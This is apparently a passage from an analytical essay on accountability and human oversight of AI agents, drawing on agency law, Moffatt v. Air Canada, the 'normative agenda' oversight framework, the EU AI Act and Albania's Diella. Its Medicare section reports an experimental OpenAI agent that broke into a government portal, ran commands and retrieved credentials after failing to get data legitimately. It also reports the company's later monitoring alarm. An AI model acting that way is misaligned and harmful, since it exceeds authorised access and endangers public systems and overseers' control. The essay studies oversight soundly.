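Organisations can also shift blame to one another. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider of a model, the integrator that builds an application on it, the deployer that uses the application and those who oversee it. If the purchasing agent began to skip third quotes after an update, the department could blame the provider, which could in turn blame the department's instructions. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that organisations routinely deploy such systems without naming anyone who is accountable.

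### The €7,000 order in the law of agency

The law of agency governs when one party's acts bind another. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority under American law if it reasonably believes, from what its principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The purchasing agent has no actual authority to order a €7,000 microscope, because the university has told it that its limit is €5,000.

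An agent that lacks actual authority may still have apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority because of something the principal did. Suppose that the supplier has received four orders above €6,000 from the same account, that the university paid for all of them, and that nobody mentioned a limit. The supplier has good reason to think that the fifth order is authorised, and the university would probably have to pay. If the university had sent its suppliers a notice of the limit, the same belief would be unreasonable. An assurance from the agent would not help the supplier, because an agent cannot create its own apparent authority.

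An order can therefore be invalid under the university's rules but still binding in law. A human buyer who exceeded the limit might have to compensate the university. If there was no apparent authority, a buyer who had claimed authority might have to compensate the supplier. A program can't compensate either of them, so whoever loses money has to seek payment from the people and organisations behind it.

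Strictly, the purchasing agent is not a legal agent. A comment in the *Restatement* classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court might therefore treat the order as the university's own act, which might give the supplier an even stronger claim. The definition of actual authority is also hard to apply to a program because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A court could avoid that difficulty by asking how a reasonable reader would understand the instructions, which requires no finding about the software's internal representation.

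Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems that software agents share with human ones. An agent may have wide discretion, know things its principal does not, and serve somebody else's interests. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts these will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and allocate liability.

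The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a simpler case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the airline's website, the fare was not available after travel. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt damages of about 650 Canadian dollars.

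The Moffatt decision illustrates how little a tribunal may need to know about the software. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal could compare it with the airline's policy without establishing why the chatbot gave that answer. However, it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that places orders.

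California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a similar excuse. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, so the law does not make the defendant liable for everything the system does.

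### The agent in the Medicare portal

A 2026 case tested accountability for an agent that exceeded the limits of its task without anyone noticing for nearly eight weeks. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI's models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

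Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. The agent found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

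OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing past activity after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It notified Services Australia about a month later, through an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | To whom | Main content |
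|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI's security team | Services Australia | The model ran instructions on the server; no evidence that it accessed credentials |
| 17–18 September | Services Australia | The responsible minister and her office | An incident of "low impact" |
| 24 September | The prime minister | The public | The breach, and his criticism of the delay |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The public | An apology; the model had retrieved credentials |
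| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon | A parliamentary committee | The reasons for the delay; a further apology |
| 23 November | The responsible minister | Parliament | Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

Both OpenAI's and the government's accounts changed. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement said that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, since the email described only what its review had found so far. The government also had to revise its account. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI's statement then disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian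 health agency's reporting system.

The October hearing was the clearest example of a debating phase. Committee members could question Kwon, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed giving notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he conceded that it should have given notice even with partial information. The government could demand an account only because OpenAI had first volunteered one. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

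The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but the criticism had few immediate consequences. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Parliament that reporting such incidents was currently at their own discretion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, that nobody had formally reported a crime. This supports the premise's claim about norms, since the government could criticise the delay but had no reporting deadline to enforce.

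On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The prime minister went further and promised that national standards would require notification. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and expects to put legislation before Parliament in 2027. It released the review's recommendations but not its findings.

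Another recommendation is to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm. It could apply to a developer that took no reasonable measures to stop its model from causing harm (UA.News, *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*). The duty would belong to the company, so a court would not have to decide whether the model had duties. Prosecutors would have to prove more than the harm, for instance that the company had ignored warning signs (Edison, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*).

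None of the accounts in the table came from the agent. OpenAI explained the agent's conduct by saying that the model had "had difficulty obtaining that information" and had taken actions the company had not authorised. In Kibble's terms, this explains the actions by a goal but does not justify them. It also leaves open whether the model lacked the restriction to published statistics, misread it or disregarded it.

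The agent could have helped most in June by reporting that the portal had refused its request and that it had found another way in. An accountability agreement could have made such a report automatic. However, an agent that disregarded the limit might not have reported anything, and recognising the limit well enough to report a breach might have kept the agent from committing one.

OpenAI already had records of the run but had not found the breach in them. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI has also added an outside control. It now monitors its models during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales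 government of another improper access within 48 hours.

That alarm serves much of the purpose a report from the agent would have served, and it works even if the agent represents no norms. But it cannot show how the model interpreted the refusal. To find that out, OpenAI would have to ask the model, whose answer might be unreliable, or rerun the task with the limit reworded.

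## How people can oversee an agent through its role

The fifth premise, that institutions can oversee conduct only if people can trace it to the norms of a role, is more plausible as a claim about knowing when to stop an agent than as a claim about being able to stop it, where it is too strong. A stop button works whether or not anyone has written down a duty, but people may need those norms to know when to press it. For example, the alarm that OpenAI added after the Medicare breach goes off once a model has begun to use the internet in an unexpected way, so somebody first had to decide what the company expected.

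### Approving each action or reviewing the totals

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux develop the example of a secretary agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour.

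If she approved every item, at 40 items an hour and a minute for each, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour on approvals and might as well answer much of the mail herself. She could approve faster, but people stop watching a system closely when it is usually right, and odd events begin to look normal to them.

She could instead review the totals every week. Suppose the agent declined 30 meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Most of the refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free hours. The total doesn't show this, so a student may go weeks without supervision before anyone notices. The agent may also forward a confidential, unpublished manuscript to a colleague with a reason to see it, then to another, until six people have it. A weekly count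 would show the six messages, but by then it would be too late to take the copies back.

A table of refusals by type of correspondent would immediately show the pattern with the students, but the leader would ask for it only if she already had in mind that students should come before journalists.

### Setting an agenda before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write down such commitments before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. It has four kinds of content, shown here with partly invented entries:

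| Content | Secretary agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Deal with routine mail and keep the diary workable | Supply the laboratories at a reasonable price |
| Limits of authority | May decline meetings, may not send out unpublished work | May order up to €5,000, may not approve its own orders |
| Considerations | Supervision usually matters more than press interviews | Bidders are entitled to a fair comparison |
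| Escalation conditions | A student asks a second time after a refusal | Two duties conflict, or a bidder has ties to the laboratory |

Much of the agenda comes from the leader's own roles. As a supervisor, she owes her students time, and her institution and her funder restrict what she may disclose. These roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report. The agenda should specify what the agent should do in such cases.

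The entries are reasons that further facts can defeat. For example, the agent may normally decline a journalist's unsolicited request, but not if the journalist is also a longtime collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such exceptions in advance, so they expect the leader to keep revising the entries.

In the specification phase, she writes the agenda and can try it on simulated mail. In the action phase, the agent works without her approval unless it meets an escalation condition. The agenda sets these conditions, so it supplements live intervention by determining when she steps in. In the inspection phase, she reads the week's record, finds the refused students, realises she had a commitment she never wrote down, and adds it to the agenda. The record may also contain choices that the agenda left open, and the students may object to a ranking that she finds acceptable.

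None of this helps the students whom the agent turned away in the first week. The method suits harms that build up slowly and can be repaired. To prevent a manuscript leak, the limit has to be right from the start, and a technical block on attachments might work better than an agenda.

The software must represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions, keep records that a person can actually read and compare with the agenda, and apply revisions before the next inspection. A million machine-readable justifications would fail the second requirement even if each were correct. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires all three and the software cannot meet them all. They believe that current agents fall short, and cite the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues. That test gave no failure rates, so it is weak evidence for such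 a general claim.

### Four failures

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can break down. The examples below adapt their secretary case.

| Failure | Example | Where the fault usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes down that supervision matters more than interviews | The leader |
| Translation | She writes that students usually come first, and the software turns this into a rule to accept every student | The provider of the software |
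| Compliance | The agent has a usable limit on sending out manuscripts and sends one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The leader stops reading the records for a month and misses the refusals | The leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

A translation failure can look like a compliance failure to an outside observer. If the agent forwards a manuscript the day after the leader forbade it, the new limit may never have reached the agent, or the agent may have received the limit and violated it. The record can help people determine which happened if it includes the version of the agenda that the agent was using.

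The leader shares some of the blame for compliance failures with the provider, because she chose to use the agent. If its provider had published tests in which it often crossed such limits, she should not have given it access to manuscripts. Baum and colleagues accept this, because they treat deciding whether to deploy as part of the overseer's duty.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

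Suppose the agenda was sound and the leader read every record, but a confidential draft still leaked through an exchange nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea from Kiener's earlier work. The word "strict" comes from law, where a strict liability offence requires neither intention nor negligence.

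Answering here means giving reasons, and it does not imply blame. The leader may justify what happened by showing that nothing was done wrong, or offer an excuse, which admits a wrong but denies that she deserves blame for it. She can also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If she can do none of these, she owes an acknowledgement or an apology.

The leader owes her answer to particular people. In Hohfeld's terms, the collaborator whose draft leaked has a power to put her under a duty to respond, and he keeps that power even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The provider may have to answer as well, but the leader still owes a full explanation.

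The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. The leader had no such opportunity because she could not foresee the leak. Kiener replies that she had an earlier one when she wrote the agenda, since she could have taken precautions against leaks in general, and doing so would have been a response to the same reasons.

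The disagreement is about whether a chance to guard against leaks counts as a chance to respond to this leak. If it does, answerability needs some limit, because almost everyone had an earlier chance to do something about almost any harm. The leader's role provides that limit, since she answers for confidential work because her position requires her to protect it, but not for a visitor who misses a train on the way to a meeting the agent arranged. This supports a modified form of the fifth premise, because the norms that matter most here belong to the overseer's role rather than the agent's.

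### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Two leaders might write identical agendas and inspect them equally well, but only one might receive the strange message that leads to a leak. Only that leader then has to explain a harm, which seems unfair. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal redistributes this luck without removing it. They reply that bad luck does not become a fault, because the unlucky leader can offer an excuse, and that accepting some luck is part of holding a role. This is convincing as long as having to explain does her little harm. If her employer counts every explanation against her, she is still penalized for bad luck.

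A more practical worry is that agendas and inspection records could create an appearance of control. A leader could copy a standard agenda, sign the weekly inspection form unread and still have complete records. Baum and colleagues reply that their framework makes such empty oversight easier to recognise, though they do not claim that it prevents it. They argue that a ticked checklist is visibly different from a set of reasons, and that a leader who only completed the forms is still accountable. Someone still has to check for empty oversight, and an auditor could do so by planting a known breach in the records and seeing whether the overseer finds it.

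They also concede that overseeing an agent is demanding and that an overseer without support will fail at it. Their account of responsibility covers one person who supervises one or more agents, and they leave organisations and groups of overseers to later work. The purchasing agent works for a department, so its case differs from theirs. The university can bring it closer by naming one person who sets the agent's agenda and answers for it.

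### What a written role adds for the purchasing agent

A university can take most of the buyer's agenda from its existing purchasing rules and the job description it probably already has. A written role also remains after the person who configured the agent leaves, and the laboratories and auditors can read it.

Before the agent starts, the finance office can list everything its login allows and check whether the role grants the power to do each thing, using Marino and colleagues' tests for whether powers and abilities match. The login might let the agent place a €9,000 order, register a new supplier and change a delivery address. If the role includes none of these powers, the office should remove the access or extend the role and state why. The check can also show whether the agent lacks access it needs. Marino and colleagues warn that an agent may fail at a task, with critical results at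 worst, because nobody connected it to the tools the task requires. For example, an agent with a duty to report conflicts of interest needs a working channel to the finance officer.

The written role should name the people the agent escalates to. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on accountability commonly call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule. A named deputy could have granted an exception for the €4,000 part while the finance officer was away. The role should also set a time limit for a reply and specify what the agent should do if nobody answers.

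Each entry in the agent's log can cite the duty, permission or power that the agent relied on:

| Act | Norm cited | Facts on record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a freezer for €3,200 | Power to order up to €5,000; duty to get three quotes, fulfilled | Three quotes with dates |
| Ordered a part for €4,000 | The same power; duty to get three quotes, breached | Two quotes, the confirmed delivery date and the waiver |
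| Rejected a quote of €9,000 for a freezer | Permission to disregard token bids | The other quotes, all near €3,200 |

With such a log, the finance officer can search for every order that breached the three-quote rule. If 12 of the year's 15 waivers come from one laboratory, she will see a pattern that she would probably have missed by reading orders one at a time. The purchasing system should fill in the facts, since the agent's own account may be unreliable, but only the agent can give its reason for rejecting a quote.

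When the role ends, the university has to remove the agent's access as well as its authority. Otherwise the old agent could still place orders without authority, just as the bankrupt broker could still sell. The finance office should cancel the login, any stored payment details and any access that the agent passed on to other programs. It should also tell the suppliers, who might otherwise reasonably rely on orders from the old account, and hand any unfinished duties to the new buyer.

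### The overseer's own role

The finance officer needs a role description too. Her duties would be to set and revise the agenda, read the log at fixed intervals, reply to escalations in time and answer people who have been harmed. To carry them out, she needs the power to grant exceptions, cancel orders and suspend the agent without asking the department that wants the freezer.

The person overseeing the agent also needs to be able to do what her role requires. If the university makes her responsible for stopping the agent but only the IT office can disable its login, she cannot stop it on a Sunday, when that office is closed. She needs time each week to read logs and enough training to recognise a token bid. The head of the department would be a poor choice for this role even with the time and training, because the head may be the one who tells the agent to invent quotes.

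### Current rules and guidance

The EU's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the university could choose whether to adopt such measures.

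These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agenda in advance is compatible with Article 14, and that the deployer could be responsible for writing it under Article 26. They leave open whether writing an agenda could modify the system so substantially that the deployer takes on the provider's duties. This uncertainty could discourage deployers from writing detailed agendas, even though the law is meant to promote such care.

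Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before they use it, allocate responsibility among the people involved, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action. This is close to a normative agenda, though the framework puts more weight on approval at set points.

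In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. In it, the institute asks how organisations should identify an agent, restrict what it may access and connect its actions to the people who authorised them. Answers would help the university withdraw a login or trace an order, but an authorised identity does not include a duty to get three quotes.

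The AI Act and the Singapore framework give responsibilities only to people and organisations. The American paper treats the agent as something to identify and restrict, and imposes no duties on anyone. None of the three requires an agent to represent the norms of its role, although an agent that did so would make several of their aims easier to meet.

### Albania's AI minister

Rules that place every duty on people don't specify which roles people may give to software. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a program called Diella an unusually high role by appointing it as a minister to tackle corruption, according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. Albania's National Agency for Information Society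 built it using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Rama promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. The government gave no details at the time of how people would oversee it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

The legal basis was narrower than the announcement. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), two presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September 2025 made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, but gave Diella itself no duties. When Rama let the avatar address parliament, he explained that it was using his speaking time because the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

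The speech defended the appointment on the grounds that the constitution is about duty and transparency, not flesh and blood, according to a rough translation of Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*. This resembles the first two premises, under which duties belong to a position regardless of who fills it. But a minister's duties include answering to parliament, which can remove a minister it no longer trusts, and a program has no career to lose if it is removed.

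Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor the law. More broadly, two Albanian non-governmental organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that Albania's existing instruments offered technical guidance on AI but no clear legal obligations and no mechanisms for oversight or responsibility.

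Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government in early 2026. She had agreed to appear as the website's assistant but not as a minister, and she wants €1 million. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed the case to proceed. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Although the allegation does not concern the program's own conduct, it exposes a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister, because whoever configures the software and supplies its data can still be corrupt. Later that month, Rama nevertheless defended Diella at the United Nations as a way to make the state more accountable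 (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

The Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional, because it found that it could not review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had chosen. But the court did describe Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the government. It reasoned that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility stays with the official who holds that power by law.

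The court also set conditions for using AI in public office. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists among them a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had examined questions nobody had raised. Two others dissented and would have decided the case on its merits, because in their view only a natural person can be a minister and bear the political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

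The majority and the dissenters agree that Diella cannot hold a minister's powers, but they disagree about whether the title does harm. The dissenters have a point, because a bidder who believes a program awarded a contract may not know which official to challenge.

It is unclear whether Diella has ever decided a tender. Under the ruling, it could compare the bids while an official with the legal power to award the contract decided. If that official signed every recommendation unread, the legal requirement about who holds the power would be met, but the program would in effect make the choice. The official needs what the finance officer needs, including time to read the bids and freedom to disagree.

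A university can go further than the Albanian government in giving an agent authority, because it writes its own purchasing rules and can treat an agent's click as an order. It should still ask whether the role works only if its holder has something to lose. A minister's role does, because parliament's control depends on the threat of dismissal. An agent with nothing to lose can still serve as a buyer if the finance officer can inspect its orders, suspend it and answer to the losing bidder.
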